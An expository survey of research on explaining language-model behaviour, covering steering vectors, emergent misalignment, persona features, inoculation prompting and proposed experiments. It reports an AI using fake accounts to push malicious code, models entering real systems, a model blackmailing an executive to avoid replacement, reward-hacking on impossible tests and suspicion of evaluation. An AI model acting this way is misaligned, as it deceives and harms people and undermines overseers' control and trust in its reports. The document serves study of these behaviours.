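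The researchers suggest calling Mythos 5's behaviour "motivated reasoning". The model often defended its belief that the maintainer was simulated with poor arguments. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI from a file of instructions for Claude. A human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file, so by the law of likelihood it is hardly evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did.

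A general tendency to see simulations would produce the same one-sided errors as motivated reasoning. Researchers could tell the two apart by reversing the incentive. They could give Mythos 5 a task that it is allowed to complete only if a certain customer is real, and make the evidence about the customer ambiguous. If its reasoning is motivated, its bad arguments should now favour "real", whereas if it tends to see simulations, they should still favour "simulated".

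In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. The newer models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. If suspicion explains it, more realistic scenarios should make the newer models less suspicious and more likely to attack. If training explains it, greater realism should have little effect on how often they attack.

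Anthropic judged the July incident harshly. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes severe overreach and dishonesty. Creating fake accounts was certainly deceptive in form. But if the model thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it would be closer to bluffing in a game. How well "dishonesty" fits therefore depends partly on what the model believed, which the replay couldn't establish.

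The excuse is more plausible in four other incidents, where the belief came from the prompt itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that got into real systems after reading that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration mistake. The obvious experiment is to remove the false statement from those exercises and keep everything else the same.

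### Choosing for oneself and guessing for others

People tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In the classic 1977 experiment, students read a story, chose between two options and estimated how many people would choose the same. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tried this on four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They had each model play 40 students, but the students mostly chose the same option. In a story about a term paper, all 40 of GPT-4's students preferred to work alone. The effect can only show up if the students' choices differ, so the researchers told the model which option it had chosen.

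Each model's estimates then differed significantly with the assigned choice in three of the four stories. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models have the false consensus effect, and mention that they also found it when the models chose freely. In the main experiment, however, the choice was stated in the prompt, so a model might raise its estimate for an option because the prompt mentions it, without projecting any preference of its own.

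A shift in the estimate also isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose someone has no idea how many people prefer each of two options and considers every percentage equally likely. Their own choice is one piece of evidence about people in general, and by Bayes' rule it raises the share they should expect for that option from one half to two thirds. Two reasonable people who chose differently could therefore give estimates for the same option that are 33 percentage points apart. We can test whether a model projects its own choice onto others before we decide whether doing so would be a mistake.

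A later study, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), varied what a model was told about its own identity. The researchers asked models to pair good and bad words with the names of AI systems. On its public website, GPT-4o paired the words in favour of "GPT" over "Gemini" 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's developer interface, where it didn't reliably identify which model it was, the figure was 53%, close to chance. The figure rose to 94% when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini.

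The researchers tested two rival explanations. The first was that the name in the prompt was enough to elicit positive words. "You are not ChatGPT" contains the same name but didn't have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT", which is convincing evidence against this explanation. The second was that the models were only playing a role. When the researchers also instructed them to be unbiased, Gemini's preference didn't change. This evidence is weaker, because a model could still be playing ChatGPT and fail to play it without bias. The study also measures how favourably a model treats its assigned self, not what it expects of others.

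A third result makes projection of knowledge seem less likely. The team game in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* requires a player to notice who has missed an event in a room. When recent models had to act without writing out any reasoning, the best matched people at judging what a teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising that they themselves had missed something. A model that worked out what others know by consulting its own knowledge should have been at least as good at judging its own knowledge as a teammate's. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at both, so the game provides less evidence about how they do these tasks when they can reason in writing.

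A proper test has to change what a model is inclined to choose, without putting the choice in the prompt. Fine-tuning can do this:

1. Take a model that anyone can download, and make 40 copies. Train 20 copies on examples in which the model itself chooses the train over the plane, and 20 on the same examples with the plane.
2. Leave other people's preferences out of the examples.
3. Check in new situations that the two groups really choose differently.
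4. In a fresh conversation, ask each copy what percentage of travellers would take the train.

Suppose the copies that prefer trains give an average estimate of 62%, and the others give 48%. Projection would predict this 14-point difference. But training on trains may also have made the word "train" more prominent in everything those copies write. As a control, we could ask the copies what percentage of long journeys were by train last year, which is a question of fact. If those estimates also differed by 14 points, we would not need projection to explain the first difference. If they differed by 2, most of the effect would be specific to estimates of what people prefer.

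We could also ask about a traveller who is known to hate trains. A copy that uses its own choice only because it lacks better information should ignore that choice here. We also have to compare different copies, because even if a thousand answers from one copy measure its behaviour very precisely, its estimate might be high because of some accident in its training. Heyes varied the colour of the goggles among chimps for much the same reason.

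### An experiment on the bedtime messages

Most explanations of Claude's bedtime messages predict different replies when a conversation is changed, so we can test them by editing a conversation and seeing what Claude writes next. We would start with ordinary conversations that don't mention sleep, preferably donated by users, because invented ones might look like tests. We would use the API so that we could choose whether to include the published system prompt.

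Four changes would separate most of the candidate explanations: pasting in a long document on a dull subject, spreading the same amount of text over many messages, stating that it is 8:30 in the morning, and removing the system prompt.

| Proposed cause | Long document | Same text, many messages | "It is 8:30 am" | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed chance in every reply | Same | Same | Same | Same |
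| A nearly full context window | More | Same | Same | Same |
| A wrong guess about the time | Same | Perhaps more | Fewer | Same |
| Signs that the user has worked for hours | Same | More | Perhaps fewer | Same |
| Something in the system prompt | Same | Same | Same | Fewer |

The second column compares many messages with one long document, and the other columns compare the edited conversation with the original. Without the many-message version, we couldn't separate the effect of a full context window from that of a long working session, since the two nearly always occur together in ordinary use.

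"Character tic" has no row because, even on the generous reading, it makes a prediction only for the last column ("Same"). Its defenders would have to say in advance what triggers the tic, because once they had seen the results they could describe any pattern as Claude's character.

Each change should appear in a random half of the conversations, as in UK AISI's study of 12 factors. This would also show whether one change's effect depends on another. For example, a stated time might matter only in long conversations. Two people who don't know which version they are reading would decide whether each reply tells the user to rest. We would look only at the first reply after the edit, because Claude's later replies might copy that one. We could test copying by inserting one bedtime message into the earlier conversation. If that made Claude much more likely to send another, copying would explain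 why some users got the message three times in a night.

The number of replies we need depends on how common the messages are. If 10% of Claude's replies contain one, and a change doubles that rate, about 200 replies with the change and 200 without it would give us an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one in 10,000 replies contains one, we would need about 235,000 of each. We should therefore run a small trial first to estimate the rate.

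We also need to check that Claude notices the stated time and believes it. We could ask Claude in another copy of the conversation what time it is for the user. If it answers correctly there but still says good night in the main copy, a wrong guess about the time is a much less likely explanation.

To test whether Claude is projecting a nearly full context window onto the user, we would fill the window while the user mentions having slept well and just had coffee. In separate copies of the conversation, we would also ask Claude to rate how tired the user is. If Claude is projecting, a fuller window should produce both more bedtime messages and higher ratings. If the messages become more frequent but the ratings stay the same, Claude may just be using phrases that tend to end long conversations. However, Mythos 5 answered direct questions about the maintainer correctly and attacked anyway,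 so Claude's ratings, which also come from direct questions, may not reflect whatever produces its bedtime messages.

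## Testing whether a label names something inside the model

Researchers who can record and alter a model's activations can test a label without relying on the model's answers to questions. They can look for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to the label, then change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### From a word to a direction

Suppose we want to know whether "tired" names anything inside a model. The usual method has five steps:

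1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in tiredness and in as little else as possible.
2. Record the model's activations on each set, average them, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction.
3. Measure how far the activations in a new conversation extend along that direction.
4. Check whether this number predicts anything about texts that played no part in the first two steps.
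5. Steer the model, by adding some of the direction to its activations, and see whether its behaviour follows.

A real model computes thousands of numbers at each stage, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the activations average (5, 6) on the tired texts and (2, 2) on the rested ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). If the activations in a new conversation are (4, 3), then

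projection = 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8

The rested texts average 2.8 on this measure and the tired ones 7.8, so the new conversation lies 40% of the way from rested to tired. To steer it to the tired average, we add three times the direction. That gives (5.8, 5.4), which has a projection of 7.8.

Collecting the texts gives "tired" a definite meaning, which is whatever separates the two sets. This may not be tiredness. If most of the tired texts take place at night, the direction may represent night instead. Computing the direction adds no evidence for the label, since any two sets of texts that differ will almost certainly have different averages. The projection adds a measurement that can conflict with what the model writes. Trying the direction on new texts is the first step that could show the label is wrong, and steering shows whether the model's behaviour depends on the direction.

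Work on whether models represent truth shows how a label can fail on new texts. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) recounts how researchers trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using only affirmative sentences. The probe then failed on negated sentences, so it had not learned to detect truth in general. Later researchers found two directions, one that tracks truth on new topics and one that also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

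### Desperation and blackmail

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) applies these steps to 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also recorded activations on emotionally neutral texts and removed the main patterns in them, so that the directions would mainly reflect emotion.

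They then tested the directions on messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning. They also varied the dose in the sentence "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". The projections changed as the dose became dangerous, even though only the number was different, so the directions do more than detect emotional vocabulary.

The most striking results come from a test in which the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version recognised the test so well that it never blackmailed anyone. They steered the model with vectors 5% as long as a typical activation.

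| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The results for the other emotions are evidence against the idea that any disturbance to the activations makes a model behave badly. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Mild steering towards "angry" increased it, but strong steering reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with.

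Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. Steering towards "desperate" could make the model cheat without showing any emotion in its writing, so someone who read only the replies would have had no reason to mention desperation.

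It is unclear whether the model was desperate. The same directions respond to the emotions of users and of characters in stories, and they follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, with no sign of a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and say that it doesn't imply any feeling. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even this term is too strong, because emotions in living things narrow attention, speed up decisions and shift motivation, while Claude's representations do none of this. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly interprets the results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

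The disagreement is mostly about how much the label includes. The experiments support the claim that a representation of desperation makes this model more likely to blackmail people, but not the further claim that the model has everything we associate with desperation. The result still matters if the model is "just" simulating a character, because the model does its work by producing that character, the Assistant, and whatever shapes the Assistant also shapes what the model does.

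### Training on insecure code

A harder case for labels is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect with bad advice on health, law and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, a model they had trained on wrong advice about car maintenance listed robbing a bank first.

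When a model fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaves on many other subjects, people often say that it has adopted a bad persona. If they mean only that it now misbehaves widely, "bad persona" just summarises the behaviour. A more interesting claim is that the model learned to write as unpleasant characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning made it more likely to write as one of them. Such a character would be more likely to write insecure code, so training on that code would also make the model more likely to say the other things the character tends to say.

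Wang and colleagues looked for such a character without deciding in advance what it would be. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a combination of features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity on a set of test questions had risen most after fine-tuning. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

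The strongest feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in their main comparison from every aligned one.

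The best evidence that the label is more than a new name comes from models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples. The feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but tests of behaviour found no misalignment until the share reached about 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A label that only summarised behaviour couldn't have been used to predict the misalignment, because the tests had not yet found any misbehaviour to summarise.

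Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for texts connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. That fits the claim that the character comes from pre-training, though a stronger test would be to retrain the model without such stories and see whether insecure code still had the same effect.

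The label "a bad persona" is still too simple. Six of the other nine features that Wang and colleagues kept relate to sarcasm, satire or understatement. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice also gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them.

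### The same answers to a different request

If training strengthens a bad character because a bad character would write insecure code, giving the code an innocent reason should weaken the effect. Betley and colleagues had already found that training on insecure code caused much less misalignment when the code was requested for educational purposes.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a technique. They added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each unchanged training example and removed it when they tested the model. The fine-tuned model still wrote insecure code, but the broader misalignment nearly disappeared.

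The law of likelihood helps to show why. Suppose an evil assistant would write insecure code half the time and a helpful one 1% of the time. Each insecure answer then favours "evil" over "helpful" by a factor of 50. If the prompt tells the assistant to be evil, a helpful assistant that follows instructions might also write such code half the time, and the answer favours neither. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but Tan and colleagues suggest that the added line makes the answers less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole.

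Their controls support this. A line that described the insecure code more specifically also worked, but a similar line that didn't mention any flaw in the code failed, as did an irrelevant string of characters. In a separate experiment, they taught a small model that "Alice" writes in capital letters and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Lines that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the associations, so the effect depends on what the model has learned to associate with a line.

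Two other results are harder to explain. Tan and colleagues produced misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the line about being evil reduced that misalignment too. They suggest that the model somehow perceives malice in these answers. That explanation could be given for almost any training data, so it needs an independent check. One would be to test, before training, whether the "toxic persona" feature is more active on these answers than on answers that express popular tastes.

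The inoculated models also became broadly misaligned again when a prompt they had never seen in training told them that they write insecure code. Inoculation may therefore tie the bad behaviour to certain prompts without removing it, as if the character were still available.

### One villain or several

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) explains emergent misalignment without appealing to a character inside the model. It compares the model's representation of each test question before fine-tuning with the average for the training examples. The closer the question is to that average, the more evil the answer tends to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that the closer question always got the more evil answer.

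This may be compatible with the persona explanation. Distance from the training examples predicts which questions will get bad answers, while a persona is supposed to explain why the bad answers resemble each other. A bad character could simply appear more often when a question resembles the training examples. But the paper also reports that the effect of fine-tuning differs fundamentally from a change of persona, which conflicts with the idea that fine-tuning just switches the model to an evil character. It also reports that no general direction for misalignment carries over from one fine-tuned model to another. This is hard to reconcile with the features that Wang and colleagues found in all their misaligned models, and running both methods on the same models would settle the question.

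A single evil character should also have a fairly consistent view of itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad advice about finance, medicine and extreme sports chose the misaligned AI in at least 96% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, security and law chose the aligned AI every time. Yet over ten attempts at each test question, the security and law versions each gave at least one harmful answer to more than 90% of the questions.

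Saying that an evil character might lie about being evil doesn't explain why training on legal advice produces a model that lies about it, while training on financial advice produces one that admits it. Weckauff and colleagues have some early evidence for a different account. Within each version of the model, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment, so one could change without the other.

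Harmful training may also damage the model's ability to play any character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 people, using a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. However, the figure was 48% after training on secure code, so harmless training could account for more than half of the rise, leaving 25 points attributable to the insecure code. Costa and Vicente also found that the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions in a version of Qwen3 trained on insecure code than in one trained on secure code. They present this damage as an addition to the persona explanation, since training could both move the Assistant towards a villain and blur the differences between characters.

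"It adopted a bad persona" is therefore a real explanation when it refers to features that come from pre-training, grow stronger during fine-tuning and change the model's answers when researchers alter them. The evidence doesn't support the phrase's suggestion that a single, self-aware villain takes over.

### How far from the Assistant?

Wang and colleagues named a feature after finding it, but Chen and colleagues start with the name when they build "persona vectors", which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They describe a trait in ordinary language, such as a tendency to flatter people. An automated procedure then produces responses with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Researchers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait, or use it to monitor whether fine-tuning has made the trait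 stronger. Because they choose the name before they find the vector, the vector may turn out not to fit the name.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 275 roles, including reviewers, pirates and ghosts. They had three models answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts, kept the answers that fitted the role, and averaged the activations. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the Assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations for the normal Assistant minus the average for all the roles.

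Steering along the axis changed who the model claimed to be. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience.

They also followed the projection through simulated conversations. It stayed near the Assistant's usual range in conversations about coding and fell when users discussed their emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. Lu and colleagues call this "persona drift". The label can be tested because they measured drift separately from harm. In Qwen, the further an answer was from the Assistant, the more likely the model was to answer the next question harmfully. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.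 The kind of character also matters, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

To prevent drift, they put a lower limit on the projection:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the axis (with length 1), h · v is the projection and τ is the limit. If the projection is 4.8 and the limit is 6, the minimum is −1.2, so the formula adds 1.2 times the axis and brings the projection up to 6. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Applying this limit at several layers (the successive stages of a model's computation) reduced harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The evidence is limited because other models played the users and none of the three models tested was among the most capable.

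The axis would make it possible to test "character tic" against drift as an explanation. As a conversation moves away from the Assistant, Claude should tell people to go to bed less often if the habit belongs to the Assistant's character, and more often if it comes from drift.

### A dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had run so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance, and they deliberately didn't correct for this, to show why the correction is needed.

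In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) show that tools for studying language models have similar problems. They took BERT, an older language model, and replaced its trained weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. A probe on its activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. This is possible because random activations still depend on the words in the review, and the probe can learn which words go with praise.

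Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the model and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed the test only in the middle layers, which shows that the control does not reject every finding.

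Méloux and colleagues also cite work in which sparse autoencoders found features that looked meaningful in random networks. This challenges anyone who believes in the "toxic persona" feature because the texts that activate it have an obvious theme, especially since a search through 2.1 million features could find such a theme by chance. Wang and colleagues went beyond the theme by showing that the feature changes behaviour in both directions, and steering could not draw villainous answers from a random network. The similar features that Vetter and colleagues found in other models make a coincidence even less likely. Adding random directions of the same length is a useful further control for any steering experiment because it shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

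### When several explanations fit

Steering can show that a direction is able to produce a behaviour, but not that the direction causes the behaviour when nobody is steering. Steering the other way is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sonnet 4.5 stopped blackmailing when the researchers steered it towards calm, but calmness might prevent blackmail whatever the original cause was, as a sedative would.

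We learn more by returning a projection to its ordinary value and leaving everything else alone. If a misaligned model behaves well once its "toxic persona" activity is back at its level before fine-tuning, the increase was probably needed for the misbehaviour. Lu and colleagues come close to this test with a limit that moves the activations only when they leave a chosen range.

Even this test can mislead, because large networks often have more than one way to produce the same result. If either of two pathways is enough, an explanation that mentions only one will reproduce the behaviour, whichever one it mentions. Removing one pathway may change nothing because the other takes over, which researchers call the "hydra effect". Méloux and colleagues argue that such ambiguity underlies many of the field's unreliable results. The "tic" parameter in the invented sleep study had the same problem,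 because the data fixed a total but not how to divide it.

They want researchers to specify which questions an explanation from internals has to answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, and then to report how uncertain the answer is. They don't conclude that such explanations are worthless. The question "Where is the mechanism for blackmail?" may have several answers, so a researcher who finds one should check whether others fit as well. This problem doesn't arise when asking how much the blackmail rate changes if we add this vector, because that question has one answer.

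### Names and behaviour

When researchers name a feature after seeing what activates it, several names may fit equally well. The feature that Wang and colleagues called "toxic persona" could equally represent toxic speech, quotations from unpleasant people or permission to break rules, since the texts that activate it most fit all of these. To choose between the names, we could write new texts for which they imply different activations and record our predictions before measuring. For example, dialogue from a polite villain should activate a feature for bad characters but not one for toxic speech, while a list of insults with no speaker should activate only the toxic speech feature.

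The problem remains even when researchers choose the name in advance. Friedman and Duede point out that probes of a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe for truth might instead detect what experts widely believe, since the two nearly always coincide in the training examples.

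Friedman and Duede worry mainly that probes can't separate mental states that differ only in how they vary across situations. A barrister can accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent, and argue on that basis, without believing it. Both belief and acceptance guide what people say. But belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to change the evidence and the stakes and see how behaviour changes. Friedman and Duede therefore want research on models to start with behaviour in many kinds of conversation and use internal evidence as support.

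They borrow the argument from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. In one example from Krakauer and colleagues, biologists had mapped how certain electric fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the biologists realised that such signals come mostly from other fish and that prey produces narrower ones. When they tested narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

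Goldstein and Levinstein think studying internals is more promising, because behavioural evidence about language models is limited while researchers have complete access to what happens inside them. But researchers still have to work out what the numbers inside a model mean, and the most convincing studies already combine internal and behavioural evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues learned what the "desperate" direction does by counting how often the model cheated and blackmailed. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results, so the disagreement is largely about where to start.

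Internal evidence is most useful when behaviour leaves a specific question open. Some copies of Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer's project, but other copies given the same facts said the maintainer was a real person. Researchers could build a direction for "this person is real", check it on unrelated stories, and measure it in the copies that attacked. A high projection would suggest that the model represented the maintainer as real and attacked anyway, while a low one would suggest that it never considered whether the maintainer was real. To tell whether the model believed the maintainer was real or had only accepted it, researchers would also have to vary the stakes.

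### Looking for tiredness in Claude

The work on emotions suggests a similar test for the bedtime messages. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotions along different directions from the other person's. They expect models to represent fatigue too. They also describe a programming session in which the "desperate" direction became more active as the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens, which hints that a shrinking budget can affect that direction.

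We could build one direction for "the speaker is tired" and another for "the other person is tired", using dialogues in which the two kinds of tiredness vary independently. We would then measure both just before Claude replies, in conversations where the user has mentioned sleeping well.

| Explanation | Filling the context window | Steering towards "the speaker is tired" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude projects its own state onto the user | Both directions become more active, and bedtime messages increase | "The other person is tired" becomes more active, and bedtime messages increase |
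| Claude uses phrases that tend to end long conversations | Bedtime messages increase, but neither direction changes | Little change in bedtime messages |

As a control, we would steer with random directions of the same length, and with the direction for "the speaker is hungry". If steering with the hunger direction also made Claude send people to bed, the cause would be something broader than tiredness. Anthropic could run this test on Claude, but outsiders can't, because they have no access to its activations.

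## Judging a distinction that no test has yet settled

Anthropic's researchers can record and alter Claude's activations, but they still don't know whether anything in the model besides the Assistant has aims. The Assistant may be a character run by a neutral simulator, or a mask worn by something with aims of its own. Both descriptions fit almost everything anyone has seen language models do, and no observation so far distinguishes between them. We therefore have to decide what to say about the difference without a test that settles it.

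### A pile of masks

A popular cartoon shows a language model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), wearing a friendly mask. The mask is the character that users meet. The RLHF Book credits the forum user Robert_AIZI with challenging this picture in March 2023, in *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* Robert_AIZI compared the picture to a shell game in which a swindler secretly removes the ball, then asks people to guess which shell hides it. Perhaps a model is only a pile of masks, and a shoggoth is one more character it could play.

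Robert_AIZI asked for evidence of a goal that a model works towards whichever character it is playing, as an actor who wants to be famous might pursue fame through every part. Some systems would have no such goal. For example, a model might become a benevolent ruler if the first word of its prompt has an even number of letters, and turn the world into paperclips if the number is odd. At most, we could say that its underlying goal is to do one or the other.

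A commenter replied with the example of an agent that loves making little balls obey the laws of physics. Somebody could arrange the balls to simulate a creature that wants to conquer the ball world, or one that only wants a pint of chocolate ice cream. The agent's own goal is the same whichever creature the balls simulate. For a language model, the equivalent goal would be something like predicting the next word well. Robert_AIZI objected that this doesn't help with the questions people care about, such as whether the model is safe.

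Another participant noticed that people were using "goal" in two senses. It could be a summary label for the effect of the model's behaviour, or a hidden cause, meaning a representation inside the model that guides its decisions. Next-word prediction is a goal in the first sense, but a shoggoth with plans would need to have goals in the second sense.

One defender of the shoggoth view argued that whatever chooses and runs the characters must be at least as capable as they are. Robert_AIZI offered physics as a counterexample, since it runs human minds without being intelligent. The defender replied that physics simulates every particle, whether or not it matters, while a language model has to work out which details matter. This is a fair reason to expect the simulator to be capable, but it doesn't show that the simulator wants anything, and the defender granted that the evidence was not decisive.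 Willison (2025) quotes Colin Fraser's claim that "Claude is fake. The Shoggoth is real," which is the opposite of Robert_AIZI's view.

### From operating system to shoggoth

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the argument more specific. They propose that a model learns during pre-training to produce many characters, and that post-training acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Each example reply makes the characters who would give it more probable and the others less so. Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further. On this view, to predict what an AI assistant will do, we should ask what the Assistant would do.

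This theory doesn't claim that the Assistant explains everything. Marks and colleagues treat that as an open question and describe several possible answers:

- **Operating system:** The model is a neutral simulation engine, and only the characters have aims. A relaxed version allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content.
- **Router:** Post-training has added a simple mechanism that chooses which character to produce. In a model trained to keep users talking, it might try different characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of them wants to.
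- **Masked shoggoth:** The model has aims of its own, possibly very strange ones, and plays the Assistant only because that serves them.
- **Actor:** Another human-like character plays the Assistant. A faithful actor plays it as realistically as possible. An unfaithful actor may distort it, like someone playing Hamlet who has the prince demand higher pay for actors.
- **Narrative:** The model produces a whole story around the Assistant, and the plot may corrupt a character who never planned to go bad.

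Some of these are compatible. An actor is a character too, so a neutral operating system could run an actor who plays the Assistant. In the table, "operating system" means an operating system that runs no actor.

| Pair | Do they predict different behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Operating system and masked shoggoth | Only where the shoggoth's aims conflict with what the Assistant would do |
| Operating system and router | Yes. With a router, changes of character should serve a goal that none of the characters has |
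| Router and masked shoggoth | Yes, in unfamiliar situations. A shoggoth could drop every character and pursue its aims, while a router could only pick an unsuitable character |
| Operating system and unfaithful actor | Only where the actor's aims conflict with the Assistant's |
| Unfaithful actor and masked shoggoth | Perhaps. The actor's aims should be recognisably human, while the shoggoth's need not be |
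| Faithful and unfaithful actor | Only where the actor's aims conflict with the Assistant's |
| Operating system and faithful actor | No, as long as the actor stays in character |

A faithful actor's own aims never affect the text, so no conversation with the Assistant could reveal them. Researchers might still find such an actor in the model's activations, but they would first have to work out what to look for.

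The masked shoggoth idea is nearly as hard to test if the shoggoth is waiting for an opportunity. In a comment on *The Persona Selection Model* on the forum LessWrong, one of its three writers conceded that seeking power or gaming an evaluation could come from either the Assistant or something shoggoth-like, and that it is hard to tell which.

Two explanations can be easier to tell apart when their mechanisms are spelled out. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its makers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or a router might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. The denials would look the same. But if we asked about the Olympics and another 2024 event in one question, only Alice should know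 about the other event. A LessWrong commenter suggested another test, training a probe on the Assistant's lies to see whether it also detects the router's kind of deception.

### The coin that favours harmless tasks

Marks and colleagues also tested how a model writes text outside the Assistant's own lines. They had it continue a user's message that describes two tasks and a coin toss that will decide between them, then breaks off just before the result. In their example, heads means calculating the chance that two dice add up to 7, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

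The experiment used 50 versions of the message, pairing each of five tasks that Sonnet 4.5 prefers with each of five that it disprefers, and assigning heads to each side in turn. Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially higher probabilities to the results that led to its preferred tasks. The pre-trained model it was built from typically gave about even odds.

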